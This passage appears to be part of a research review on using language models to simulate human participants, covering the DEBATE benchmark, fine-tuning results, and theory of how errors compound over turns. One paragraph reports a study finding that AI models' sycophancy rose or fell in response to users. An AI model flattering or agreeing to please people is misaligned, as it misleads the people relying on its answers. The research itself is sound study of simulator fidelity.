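The two main scores compare each simulated message with everything relevant that the same person wrote in the same round. For semantic similarity, a language model turns each message into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, which is at most 1. For stance difference, GPT-4o-mini places each message on the six-point scale, and the score is the distance between the simulated and real positions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels in 90% of a test sample. Because both scores compare messages person by person, similarity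 also falls and stance difference also rises when the model merely lacks information about the person.

Chuang and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Tulu 3 (a variant of the smaller Llama), Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. The table gives simple averages across the six models.

| Measure | Next-message prediction | Mixed setting | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity, Depth topics | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
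| Semantic similarity, Breadth topics | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stance difference, Depth topics | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Stance difference, Breadth topics | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Excess length in words, Breadth topics | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of messages on topic, Breadth topics | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The loss is small compared with the gap that already exists when the whole history is human. Two positions drawn at random from six equally likely ones would be 1.94 points apart on average. On the Depth topics, next-message prediction is 1.17 points off, and the full simulation adds 0.15, which is about a fifth of the remaining distance to random guessing. (Real opinions are not spread evenly over the scale, so the true level of guessing may well be lower and the loss proportionally larger.)

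Almost all of the drop in similarity comes at the first step, when generated chats replace real ones. The stance difference grows at both steps, and on the Depth topics by about the same amount each time. The posts probably explain this. A post sums up its writer's opinion, so in the mixed setting the model gets a fresh statement of the real person's position every round. In the full simulation, it gets no such statements after round 1. Posts are less informative about what the person will write in a particular chat message, which depends mostly on what the partner has just written.

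On the Breadth topics, which have per-model scores for all three settings, the second step, from the mixed setting to the full simulation, had a small but consistent effect. Stance difference grew and similarity fell for all six models. If there were no true effect and the models were independent tests, all six would worsen on a given measure by chance one time in 64. They are not independent, because they simulated the same people, but random noise is still an unlikely explanation. The first step had a larger but slightly less consistent effect. Tulu lost no similarity, and its stance difference improved from 1.30 to 1.25.

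The similarity and stance scores exclude off-topic messages, so Tulu's result is less reassuring than it looks. Only 21% of Tulu's messages were on topic in the full simulation, down from 53% with human history. The exclusion affects the other models less, and it probably makes the loss of resemblance look smaller than it is.

Whether going off topic counts as a loss depends on how often people do it. On the Depth topics, the models' average on-topic share fell from 0.88 in next-message prediction to 0.66 in the full simulation. In the first version, the human share was only 0.58, so on this measure the generated history made the models more like people. But the February 2026 version kept only groups in which every member wrote something relevant in every phase, and it counts 5,461 of 5,791 human messages on these topics as relevant, or 94%. Compared with that figure, the same fall made the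 models less like people. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of message, so it seems safest not to treat the on-topic rate as evidence in either direction.

The change in length is clearer. When the models were given human history, their messages on the Breadth topics were already about 30 words longer than the human ones. With generated chats the excess rose to 50 words, and it stayed there when the posts were generated too. In one discussion of whether equal rights for women are a characteristic of democracy, a real participant replied to a partner with "I completely agree", while the simulated participant expressed the same agreement in 87 words. Long messages cover things that short ones leave out, so the extra words may also account for some of the fall in similarity.

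The same discussion shows how the stance score can mislead. A participant who had just posted in favour of the statement wrote in the chat that equality is society's idea and that democracy says nothing about it. The classifier rated this message "certainly disagree", while the simulated message at that point was wholly in favour, so the two scores differed by five points, the maximum possible. The person probably had not changed sides within minutes. Because people express themselves loosely, a simulator that sticks to a person's stated opinion can score badly.

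### Better predictors lost more

The models that predicted people best from real histories also lost the most accuracy when the history was generated. On the Breadth topics, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest stance difference in next-message prediction, but its error increased the most in the full simulation.

| Model | Next-message prediction | Full simulation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.01 | 1.22 | 0.21 |
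| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.05 | 1.22 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.16 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.29 | 1.39 | 0.10 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.30 | 1.29 | −0.01 |

Four models that differed by up to 0.15 with real histories were practically tied without them. Missing information would produce this pattern, because a better model makes more use of what real people wrote and so loses more when that text is gone. Its loss of resemblance is larger, but its rollouts are no worse than the weaker model's. Six models is a small sample, and part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a model with a lucky score in the first column will tend to show a larger increase. Still, the pattern means that the size of the loss is a poor way to rank simulators. For anyone who needs a rollout, the column for the full simulation is a better guide.

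The results are also hard to project onto newer models. All six models date from 2024, and five are open models that were well behind the best systems at the time. A stronger model might write better rollouts and still show a wider gap, because it would gain even more from a real history.

### Taking parts of the history away

To find out which information mattered, the researchers removed parts of GPT-4o-mini's input and reran all three settings. On the Depth topics, removing the private profile, which contains the demographic details and the initial opinion, worsened the stance difference mainly when the history was generated. This makes sense because a model with a generated history has few other clues about the person, whereas a human history includes what the person actually said.

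The result did not recur on the Breadth topics. Each cell in the following table gives semantic similarity and then stance difference.

| Removed from the input | Next-message prediction | Mixed setting | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49, 1.01 | 0.41, 1.17 | 0.40, 1.22 |
| Private profile | 0.48, 1.01 | 0.41, 1.16 | 0.39, 1.19 |
| Chats from earlier rounds | 0.49, 1.05 | 0.43, 1.17 | 0.42, 1.21 |

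Chuang and colleagues write that removing the profile reduced stance alignment in the two generated settings here as well, but the published numbers show a slight improvement (1.17 to 1.16, and 1.22 to 1.19). The profile may matter so little partly because the person's first post is still there and states much the same opinion.

The last row is more informative. When the earlier chats were real, removing them raised the stance difference by 0.04 and made the messages about seven words longer. When the earlier chats were generated, removing them did no harm, and similarity rose by 0.02. On the Depth topics, similarity in the generated settings was also no worse without them. The model learns something about the person from real chats but not from generated ones. If generated chats were merely uninformative, removing them should change nothing, so the small improvement hints that they did some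 harm, though a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence.

The same row also shows that most of the loss comes from the handful of generated messages in the current chat. Without the earlier chats, next-message prediction and the mixed setting differ only in who wrote the current chat's messages, because the posts are real in both. Similarity still falls from 0.49 to 0.43, and the stance difference rises from 1.05 to 1.17. These changes are about three quarters as large as those between the two settings when nothing is removed.

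This fits the mundane explanation that the real reply no longer suits what the simulated partner has just written. Part of the measured loss therefore reflects only the conversation taking another direction, as it might if the same people had it twice.

Researchers could use the benchmark's data to estimate how large that part is. Each Depth topic has about 20 groups, so they could match a participant with a member of another group who started from the same opinion, and compare the two people's later messages in the same way. If those messages are also about 1.3 points apart, the full simulation does as well as anyone could expect without knowing how the discussion went. A much smaller gap would mean the fault lies in the models.

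### Two verdicts on fine-tuning

The first version also tested whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would help. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand human posts, messages and opinions about the Depth topics, each preceded by its real conversation history. They tested the fine-tuned models on a later round of the same discussions, on new groups, and on two topics not used in training. The table gives the stance difference before and after training, averaged over the three tests.

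| Model | Next-message prediction | Mixed setting | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.06 → 1.14 | 1.16 → 1.32 | 1.27 → 1.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.19 → 1.30 | 1.21 → 1.38 | 1.30 → 1.41 |

Training fixed the most visible fault, message length. In the full simulation, GPT-4o-mini's messages went from almost 60 words too long to three to six words too short. But the stance difference grew in 15 of the 18 comparisons behind the table, and semantic similarity fell in 17. Chuang and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to imitate the surface of human messages without the opinions. Training also did not clearly reduce the penalty for generated history. The gap between next-message prediction and the full simulation went from 0.22 to 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini and stayed at 0.11 for Llama. Stance improved in three comparisons, all on unseen topics with generated history, which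 is the hardest test, but with only two such topics this may be chance.

The February 2026 version reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that SFT improved stance, in one case from 1.60 to 1.16, and that direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two candidate replies, could also help. The current version, with 697 groups and 2,788 participants, also finds an improvement from SFT. It tests seven models on next-message prediction and on a full simulation that again starts from the real first posts.

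This version no longer scores the chats themselves. It treats them as the means by which opinions change, and it measures the opinions in the public posts and the private reports. If *x*₀ is a participant's stance at the start and *x*₁ the stance at the end, the three errors are

- single opinion: the average of |*x*(model) − *x*(human)| over all opinions that the model had to produce,
- opinion update: the average of |(*x*₁ − *x*₀)(model) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀)(human)|,
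- convergence: the average of |ΔSD(model) − ΔSD(human)| over groups, where ΔSD is the change in the standard deviation, or spread, of the four members' stances.

For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on human turns reduced all three errors, for public and private opinions and in both settings. It also improved results for Qwen3.5 4B and Mistral 7B, and on topics the models had not trained on. But even after SFT, the errors remained larger in the full simulation, where the models run on generated history, than in next-message prediction. Both the first and the current version of the paper report this gap.

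The three errors provide less support than three independent measures would. The researchers observe that errors in single opinions and in updates are very strongly related across models. For private opinions this is almost inevitable, because the simulated participant starts from the real person's initial opinion, *x*₀. With the same *x*₀ on both sides, the second formula reduces to the first. Only the convergence error adds clearly different information.

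The training, the scoring and the verdict on SFT all changed between the two versions. The first version trained on at most seven topics and scored stance in every relevant chat message. The current version tests on about a hundred topics and scores stance in posts and private reports, where people state their opinions more deliberately. It also uses a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and, for Llama, trains far fewer parameters. Any of these changes could explain the reversal, as could a bad first training run. Nobody appears to have tested the changes one at a time.

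For the newer result, the researchers chose the best stage of training using examples from the test set, which makes the fine-tuned models look somewhat better than they would on fresh data. Some of the improvements are so large that this probably does not account for all of them. The stance results also had the same direction when human labellers or Google's Gemini 3 Pro replaced the original judge.

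### Groups that agree too much

Earlier simulations of group discussion often ended in quick agreement whatever the members' starting opinions, and the current version compares this tendency with that of human groups. Between the first post and the third, the spread of publicly stated opinions shrank by an average of 0.08 points in the human groups, 0.18 in the groups Llama simulated, and 0.11 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The spread of private opinions shrank by 0.10 among people, 0.34 for Llama and 0.06 after SFT, so the fine-tuned groups' private opinions converged slightly less than people's did.

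In the public figures, the difference of 0.10 between people and Llama is smaller than either standard error (0.17 for people and 0.14 for Llama). The method used to calculate these errors probably overstates the uncertainty, because it adds the uncertainty at the start to the uncertainty at the end as if the two were unrelated, although the same people appear at both points. Even so, the difference is too uncertain to rely on alone.

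A more detailed comparison gives firmer support. For each starting position on the six-point scale, Chuang and colleagues counted how many participants ended at each final position. Real people with extreme opinions mostly kept them, whereas too many of Llama's simulated participants moved towards the middle. On a distance measure where 0 means the same pattern of movement as in the human groups, Llama scored 0.79 for public opinions and 0.88 for private ones. SFT reduced these distances to 0.26 and 0.36, a change far too large to be due to chance.

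Missing information about particular people cannot explain the excess agreement, because it does not distort averages over many groups. The excess is a fault in the model, and it is the best evidence in the benchmark that rollouts have problems beyond conversations taking a different direction.

The paper does not establish how much of the excess comes from generated history. The figures for spread all describe full simulations, and a model that is too agreeable would also be too agreeable after a human history. Convergence error is measured in both settings and is larger in the full simulation. But it compares each simulated group with its human counterpart, so random differences from the one discussion that took place also add to the error. The DeGroot model, a much simpler classic of opinion research, illustrates the problem. It represents each person's opinion as a number that moves towards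 a weighted average of the others'. Its groups converged far too much in public, by 0.37 points, yet the paper reports that it did well on convergence error, perhaps because its predictions contain little random variation.

One possible cause of the excess convergence is how strongly simulated participants react to each other. The researchers compared each participant's change of opinion with how far their opinion initially was from their first partner's. People tended to move towards their partner. Llama's participants did so more consistently than people, and SFT brought them closer to the human pattern. The excess convergence depended on whether the participants' memory included an explicit record of their stance, and did not come mainly from the sampling settings.

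In one published conversation, a participant said that mainstream news organisations are biased and belong to billionaires, and still held that view at the end. Llama's version of this participant started from the same words, but took up its partner's talk of transparency and fact-checkers. By the third round it announced a change of heart, and it ended at "certainly agree" that news organisations do a good job. One simulated chat message also broke off to comment on "the prompt", and in a rollout such a slip stays in the history. The fine-tuned version remained distrustful to the end, though it wrote tidier sentences than the real participant.

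### Other studies that change or hold the history

DEBATE is unusual in including a middle setting. Several other studies from 2026 either keep the history human throughout or compare only the two extremes, so they provide little evidence about what happens in between.

*Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) trains user simulators to follow a stated intention. In its multi-turn test, the simulator writes at several points in a real conversation, each time after the original human text, so the simulator's earlier replies never enter the history. A "multi-turn" score of this kind averages next-turn predictions and involves no rollout, which is easy to overlook when comparing published numbers. Chen used the same design for the sales conversations, with probes after 30%, 60% and 90% of the customer's turns, to keep the divergence that accumulates in a rollout out of the comparison. The excess of willing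 customers found there therefore occurs even when none of the history is self-generated.

*PRISM-X* (2026) compares conversations with AI models in which the user's turns are either all human or all simulated. The simulated users were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree, and more eager for a personal relationship from the outset, so the conversation history did not cause that part of the gap. When the user was real, sycophancy on either side encouraged it on the other, whereas the AI model became slightly less sycophantic after a simulated user had become more so. A simulated user's relationship-seeking also depended strongly on its own previous behaviour, though this alone is not a fault, because real people also behave consistently from one message to the next. *PRISM-X* concludes that simulated conversations may look less and less human as they continue, but its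 comparison cannot show that the simulated user's own turns are the cause.

*OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants on tasks with video and sound, made the reverse substitution in one experiment, replacing all of a model's earlier answers with correct ones. Scores could improve, but often not by much. The models quickly adopted the shorter format of the correct answers but made little use of their content. The scores measure success at tasks, not likeness to people, but the shift to shorter answers resembles the result in DEBATE, where models' messages stayed shorter with real chats in the history than with generated ones.

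*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) comes closer to varying the history of a simulated person, in this case a young learner talking to a teacher. In one condition, the model answers after the original conversation. In another, it writes all of the learner's turns from the start, so its own answers replace the child's. A second model, GPT-5, adapts the teacher's side, with instructions to keep the teacher's original line and add a short bridging remark only if the line would not otherwise make sense. This is a practical compromise that keeps the teacher's questions largely the same in both conditions. A further condition puts the original conversation into the model's general instructions instead of a series of turns. Comparing that with the normal replay isolates the effect of format, which DEBATE does not separate from other effects.

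## Must small errors grow from turn to turn?

Most of the studies so far give one figure for human histories and one for generated histories, so they cannot show whether a simulator that is slightly off at turn 5 will be far off at turn 50. Each error changes the history on which all later turns depend, and this is the basis of a well-known argument that small errors will grow. The mathematics behind the argument is sound, but it only sets an upper limit on the total error and does not prove that the error will grow.

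### The quadratic bound

The argument comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. As with the model that tutored mathematics, the recordings may not show how to recover from a mistake, so one mistake can lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can compound this way, and their upper limit on the total loss grows with the square of the task's length. Wang and colleagues adapted the result to dialogue, and the derivation below simplifies theirs.

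Suppose that the model writes *H* turns, numbered from 0 to *H* − 1. The derivation needs two quantities:

- The history mismatch *D*(*t*) compares the histories that exist before turn *t* in rollouts with those in human conversations. For each possible history, take the difference between its probabilities in the two cases, ignore the sign, and add up all the differences. The result lies between 0 and 2, and is twice the total variation distance.
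- The per-turn error *e*(*t*) is the same kind of distance between the model's and the person's probabilities for the next turn, averaged over human histories. It is therefore an error in next-turn prediction.

Before turn 0 there is no history, so *D*(0) = 0. At each later step, the new history consists of the old history *h* and the turn *y* that follows it. Its probability is *p*(*h*)*p*(*y*|*h*) in a rollout and *q*(*h*)*q*(*y*|*h*) in a human conversation. The difference splits into two parts:

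*p*(*h*)*p*(*y*|*h*) − *q*(*h*)*q*(*y*|*h*) = [*p*(*h*) − *q*(*h*)] *p*(*y*|*h*) + *q*(*h*) [*p*(*y*|*h*) − *q*(*y*|*h*)]

Added up over all histories and turns without their signs, the part with *p*(*h*) − *q*(*h*) comes to *D*(*t*), and the other part comes to *e*(*t*). The two can partly cancel but cannot exceed their sum, so

*D*(*t* + 1) ≤ *D*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

A partner's reply in between cannot increase the mismatch if the partner would respond to any given history the same way in both cases. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives *D*(*t*) ≤ *e*(0) + *e*(1) + … + *e*(*t* − 1).

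Now suppose that each turn receives a score between −*R* and *R*, for instance for how well it serves some purpose. The expected scores of turn *t* in the two cases can differ by at most *R* × [*D*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)]. Adding up all the turns gives

total difference ≤ *R* × [*H* *e*(0) + (*H* − 1) *e*(1) + … + 1 × *e*(*H* − 1)],

or *R* times the sum of (*H* − *i*)*e*(*i*). An error at the first turn counts *H* times because it can affect every turn, while an error at the last turn counts once.

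If the error is 0.02 at every turn and *R* is 1, the limit for the whole conversation is 0.02 × 55 = 1.1 for 10 turns and 0.02 × 210 = 4.2 for 20, so doubling the length almost quadruples the limit. The limit for a single turn grows only in proportion to its position, from 0.2 at the tenth turn to 0.4 at the twentieth.

Wang and colleagues prove the bound for two situations. In the first, an assistant trained on logged conversations has to continue from its own replies. In the second, a simulator replaces the real user while the assistant stays the same, and the bound limits how far the assistant's score with simulated users can differ from its score with real ones. Only the simulator's turns add to the mismatch here. When one model writes both sides, every message adds to it, so a conversation of 20 messages has 20 chances to go wrong instead of 10.

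### Why the bound is a ceiling

Wang and colleagues' theorems show that errors can grow no faster than quadratically. The paper describes this as establishing quadratic compounding, but an upper bound also allows errors to grow much more slowly or not at all. The paper's experiments, which train assistants, do not measure error turn by turn.

The loss can reach this ceiling. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell found a task with only three states in which the loss grows quadratically. In the worst case, a single mistake makes every later decision as bad as possible.

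For real simulators, the bound is often too high to be informative. In the Orange study of customer-service chats, a classifier could tell single turns by the hardest-to-detect simulator from human turns with an accuracy of 0.636. This implies a total variation distance of at least 0.27, and so a per-turn error of at least 0.54. After four such turns, the bound on *D* is above 2, the largest value *D* can have, so it doesn't rule out simulated chats that have nothing in common with real ones.

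In one sense they had almost nothing in common. The classifier's accuracy on whole chats by this simulator was 0.986, which implies a *D* of at least 1.94, although both sides were simulated in that test. Yet the simulator's human ratings correspond to judges preferring its chats to real ones about 28% of the time. *D* counts any detectable difference in the history, however trivial, and the bound assumes that each difference could lose the full score. A customer who always writes "Hello" instead of "Hi" would greatly increase *D*, perhaps without affecting anything else.

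The number of conversations that drift depends heavily on whether they can recover, as a two-state example shows. Suppose a conversation is on track if its latest turn is one a person might have written, and off track otherwise. Each turn, 2% of the on-track conversations go off track. If none ever return, 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% are still on track after 20 turns and 33% are off track, which is close to the ceiling of 20 × 2% = 40%.

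Now suppose that 20% of the conversations that are off track return each turn. With *p*(*t*) for the share off track after *t* turns, the next share is

*p*(*t* + 1) = 0.8 *p*(*t*) + 0.02 [1 − *p*(*t*)] = 0.02 + 0.78 *p*(*t*).

The share stops rising when as many conversations return as leave, which happens at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%. It reaches 8% after 10 turns and then hardly changes, even over hundreds more turns. The simulator makes new errors as often as before, and the derivation above also applies to it.

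Even after a conversation recovers, its earlier errors remain in the transcript. By turn 20, 33% of these conversations have been off track at least once, including those that recovered. *D* can never fall, because it compares complete histories, which still contain those errors.

In conversation, the other speaker can sometimes correct an error. If the model has Jon promise to rent a van without asking about the stairs, a real Mara may ask whether the piano will fit, which returns the conversation to where it would have been. A simulated Mara might ask too, but she might also thank him and move on. How often simulated speakers recover has to be measured. Researchers first studied recovery at the level of single words, in the dispute over exposure bias.

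### The dispute over exposure bias

After 2015, many researchers assumed that language models did much worse when conditioned on their own earlier words, and they designed new training methods to prevent this. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages whose earlier words came either from a real article or from the model itself. Both kinds of passage had the same length and began with the same sort of real opening. Few studies of simulated conversation make the equivalent comparison with turns instead of words.

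If errors accumulated, the advantage of real text should have grown with the length of the passage. The researchers varied this length from 20 to 60 tokens and scored the next 20 tokens on several standard measures of quality and variety. Real text improved the scores by about 1% at most, and the improvement did not clearly increase with length. Tests with 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results.

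They also asked paid raters to score the continuations from 0 to 5, with 250 examples for each condition. Quality averaged 3.61 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's own text. The difference was larger for consistency with the passage, at 3.93 against 3.80, but it was about the same at all three lengths. Part of this difference is probably an artefact, because it is harder to be consistent with a passage that is itself a little odd.

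Deliberate damage had a larger effect. When He et al. replaced 30% of the words in a real passage with random ones, a standard quality score for the model's continuation worsened by about 10%. Shuffling the words also did harm, but less as the model wrote further. They concluded that language models can recover from bad input, and that this may prevent their own smaller errors from accumulating.

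The test has a loophole, which they acknowledge. A model that ignores the history would score equally well after real and generated text, even if it wrote badly. As in the DEBATE benchmark, a small drop in score with generated history therefore doesn't prove that a model is a good simulator. The test's passages were also short, whereas a single simulated message in DEBATE could be longer than 60 tokens.

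In the same year, Schmidt questioned the terms of the debate, proposing that exposure bias is a failure to generalise on some measure other than likelihood, which researchers usually leave unstated. Likelihood on unseen text shows whether a model gives enough probability to sentences that people wrote. It does not directly distinguish a sensible sentence that is missing from the test data from a malformed one, because neither is scored. A researcher worried about endless repetition, for example, has another measure in mind and should state it. On this view, methods that mix generated words into training are ways of improving generalisation, and it matters less whether they fix a separate problem caused by a model conditioning on its own words.

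Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found the accumulation of errors that He's team had not. Their measure closely follows the theory of imitation. As a stand-in for the human writer, they used a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The original GPT-2 continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. At each point, the researchers measured how far its probabilities for the next word differed from the stand-in's. They then compared the total difference on GPT-2's own text with the total on human text of the same length.

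If errors did not accumulate, the two totals would be equal. On GPT-2's own text, the total was higher by the following amounts:

| How GPT-2 chose each word | Excess error on its own text |
|---|---|
| Always the most probable word | 61% |
| Search for the most probable sequence | 70% |
| Random draw from its probabilities | 39% |
| Random draw from flattened probabilities | 25% |

The excess rose roughly in proportion to the length *l*, so the total has roughly the form *l* + *c* × *l*². Arora and colleagues describe this growth as near-quadratic, which is accurate but makes the effect sound larger than it was. The errors did accumulate, but with random draws the squared term had added only 39% to the total by the end. The bound that the researchers use would allow the total to be several hundred times as large as without accumulation.

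The way a model chooses its words also matters. He's team mostly drew words at random, so 39% is the fairest figure to compare with their results. Always taking the most probable word made the model's text much more repetitive, and such text is an unusual history even for a model that has learned the right probabilities.

Differences in text length explain part of the remaining disagreement. An excess that rises steadily to 39% at 512 tokens would average about 5% over the first 60, still more than He and colleagues found, but much closer. The measures also differ. Arora's team used a logarithmic measure with no upper limit, so a few very strange passages can dominate the average.

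The difference in training data may matter more for simulation. He's model was trained on Wikipedia, the kind of text it had to write, whereas GPT-2 was trained on general web pages and only the stand-in was trained further on Wikipedia. GPT-2 resembles an assistant model that has only been instructed to act like a person, while He's model resembles a simulator fine-tuned on human turns. Neither study varied this factor, so the explanation is a guess. The stand-in also evaluates GPT-2's stranger passages imperfectly, because it too was trained on human text.

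Arora and colleagues also explain why ordinary tests miss the problem. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, depends on the probability the model gives to each word of a human text, given the real words before it. Across different lengths of text, the logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with its error on human text but only weakly (0.40) with its average error when it continued from its own words. Tests of next-turn prediction have the same weakness, because they give the model the real earlier turns. These correlations come from a single model, so they do not show that perplexity would rank several models in the wrong order.

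### When longer conversations need not be worse

Later theorists have studied when errors have to grow at all. The quadratic bound assumes a fixed error per turn. Foster and colleagues instead start from how a model learns, and show that the error per turn can shrink as the recorded conversations get longer.

The argument is easiest to follow for an expert who always makes the same decision in the same situation. If the expert and the learner work in parallel from the same starting point, they have identical histories until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree at least once is the same whichever of them is in control. If this probability is small for whole recorded sequences, it is equally small when the learner runs alone. This avoids adding up separate errors for each step, which caused the quadratic growth.

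Because of the product rule, the usual training method for language models fits whole conversations as well as single turns, and so it controls this probability. Suppose that training selects the best of *N* candidate models on *n* recorded conversations, and that one of the candidates is exactly right. Then with probability 1 − δ,

*D*²_H ≤ 2 log(*N*/δ) / *n*.

Here *D*²_H is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between complete rollouts and complete real conversations. With a million candidates, 10,000 conversations and δ = 1%, *D*²_H is at most 0.0037. The formula does not include conversation length, so the limit is the same for 10 turns and for 1,000.

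For the task score to be independent of length as well, several conditions must hold:

- One of the candidate models must be able to reproduce the expert exactly.
- Training must use the logarithmic measure of error, as ordinary language-model training does.
- The model must apply the same settings at every step, as language models do, so that longer conversations do not require learning more rules.
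- The total score must have a fixed maximum, for example one point for a solved task, instead of a separate score for every turn.

The result is weaker when people do not always say the same thing in the same situation, as in real conversation. If every turn has its own score, keeping the total loss below a fixed level can require a number of recorded conversations that grows with the square of conversation length. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case. But for a given amount of training data, their limit on the average loss per turn still does not grow with length.

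Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. A simulated walking figure and a player of the video game Beamrider learned from sequences of 50 to 500 steps and did no worse on the longer ones. But errors grew with length in a small language task, where the model had to complete a string of three types of bracket so that each one closed in the right order. Longer strings are harder because the model has to track more brackets, and the researchers found signs that they also require a more complex network. Conversation may resemble the bracket task more than walking, because a simulated speaker at turn 40 may have to respect promises, prices and grievances from any earlier turn, while a walking figure has nothing comparable to remember.

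The condition that one candidate model must be exactly right is the hardest to accept for human conversation. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that when this condition fails, next-token training can select a much worse model than the best one available. In some cases, an available model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the real sequences, but training selects one whose squared distance is on the order of ε² × *H*, where *H* is the sequence length. For example, with ε² = 0.001 and 500 tokens, training could select a model with a squared distance of about 0.5, up to a constant factor, even though a model with a squared distance of at most 0.001 was available.

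This can happen because training rewards good predictions after human histories, and when no model is right everywhere, the best predictor may not be the best generator. The slot-machine rule that always repeats the last choice was a simple example of this conflict. The condition can also fail when a model can use only part of the history but people respond to all of it.

Changing the training objective helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues show that any method that sums separate errors for each token can multiply the overall error by a factor proportional to the sequence's length. Comparing whole sequences avoids this in principle, but it requires far too much computation. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can avoid the problem entirely for a simple class of language models. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, more computation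 can shrink the factor by any fixed ratio, for example to a tenth of its size.

These are constructed worst cases. *H* counts tokens, and a single turn may have a hundred of them. The cases show that errors can grow when a model cannot fit human conversation, but not that this is common. Foster and colleagues suspect that the accumulation seen in practice comes from difficulties with network design, data and optimisation rather than from a basic limit of next-token prediction. Neither paper's guarantees cover an assistant model that has only been told to act like a person.

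### Drift that levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors grow in user simulators themselves. They had three open models play customers in τ-bench, and at each turn compared each model's next-word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, given the same goal and history. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*q*/*p*), where *q* is the tested model's probability for a word and *p* is GPT-4.1's. The divergence is 0 when the two models agree completely and has no upper limit.

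For all three models, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns and did not keep rising, with averages between 5.8 and 6.9. The researchers also had a model rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, while new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. In that task too, the divergence fluctuated without growing steadily.

Dongre and colleagues explain this with a model much like the two-state example. New errors push the divergence up, a restoring force pulls it down, and the two balance at an equilibrium. To test the idea, they fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next:

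*D*(*t* + 1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *D*(*t*) + noise

*D* now stands for the divergence from GPT-4.1. If *b* is negative, *D* tends to fall when it is above the equilibrium, −*a*/*b*, and rise when it is below.

| Model | Slope *b* | Equilibrium | Slope *b* with reminders | Equilibrium with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
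| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

All the slopes are negative, but this is weak evidence for a restoring force. If the divergence were a constant plus independent noise at each turn, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the expected slope would be −1. Four of the six slopes are within about 0.25 of that. A slope of −1 means that the next value doesn't depend on the present one, so there is no gradual return to explain by a restoring force. In the two-state example, by contrast, the slope is −0.22, because only some of the excess disappears each turn.

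The slope of −2.44 even contradicts a stable equilibrium, because under the fitted equation a deviation would change sign and grow by 44% each turn. The more likely explanation is too little data. The equilibria are on the scale of the rewriting task, which has eight turns and therefore only seven changes.

The researchers also reminded the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7. This reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. Scores from a language model judge for how well the customers kept to their profile and goal rose by about half a point or more on a five-point scale. In the table, the equilibrium of the larger Llama model rose slightly with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

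The comparison involves no people, which is a more serious limitation for studying fidelity. GPT-4.1 reads the same generated history as the tested model. If that history has become unlike anything a customer would write, GPT-4.1 may adapt to it in the same way, and the divergence between the two models would stay level while both moved away from human behaviour. The study provides good evidence that these simulators did not move steadily further from GPT-4.1 over eight to ten turns, but little evidence about their distance from people.

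### What the curves would look like

Plotting a simulator's fidelity at each turn of a rollout shows which pattern it follows. The table uses the two-state example to show three possible results. In the growth column, conversations that go off track never return. In the plateau column, 20% of off-track conversations return each turn. The last column shows a simulator that differs from people by the same amount at every turn, so it has a gap but no drift.

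| Turn | Growth | Plateau | Constant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% on track | 98% on track | 91% on track |
| 5 | 90% | 94% | 91% |
| 10 | 82% | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 67% | 91% | 91% |
| 50 | 36% | 91% | 91% |

Late turns show whether the gap between simulated and human behaviour is still growing or has levelled off. But by turn 20, a gap that grew and then levelled off looks the same as one that was constant from the start. Only the early turns show whether the simulator was initially closer to human behaviour.

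The growth and plateau simulators are harder to tell apart in short conversations. For the difference between them to be twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 600 conversations from each at turn 5, but only about 20 from each at turn 20. However, most real conversations with assistants end long before turn 20, and the few that reach it may involve unusually patient people or unusually difficult problems. Comparisons should therefore match human and simulated conversations on length as well as turn position.

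The curve should compare the distribution of simulated turns at each position with the distribution of human turns at that position. If scores instead compare paired simulated and human turns, missing information alone can widen the gap. Each score should also cover only one turn, because a score for the whole transcript would include every earlier error.

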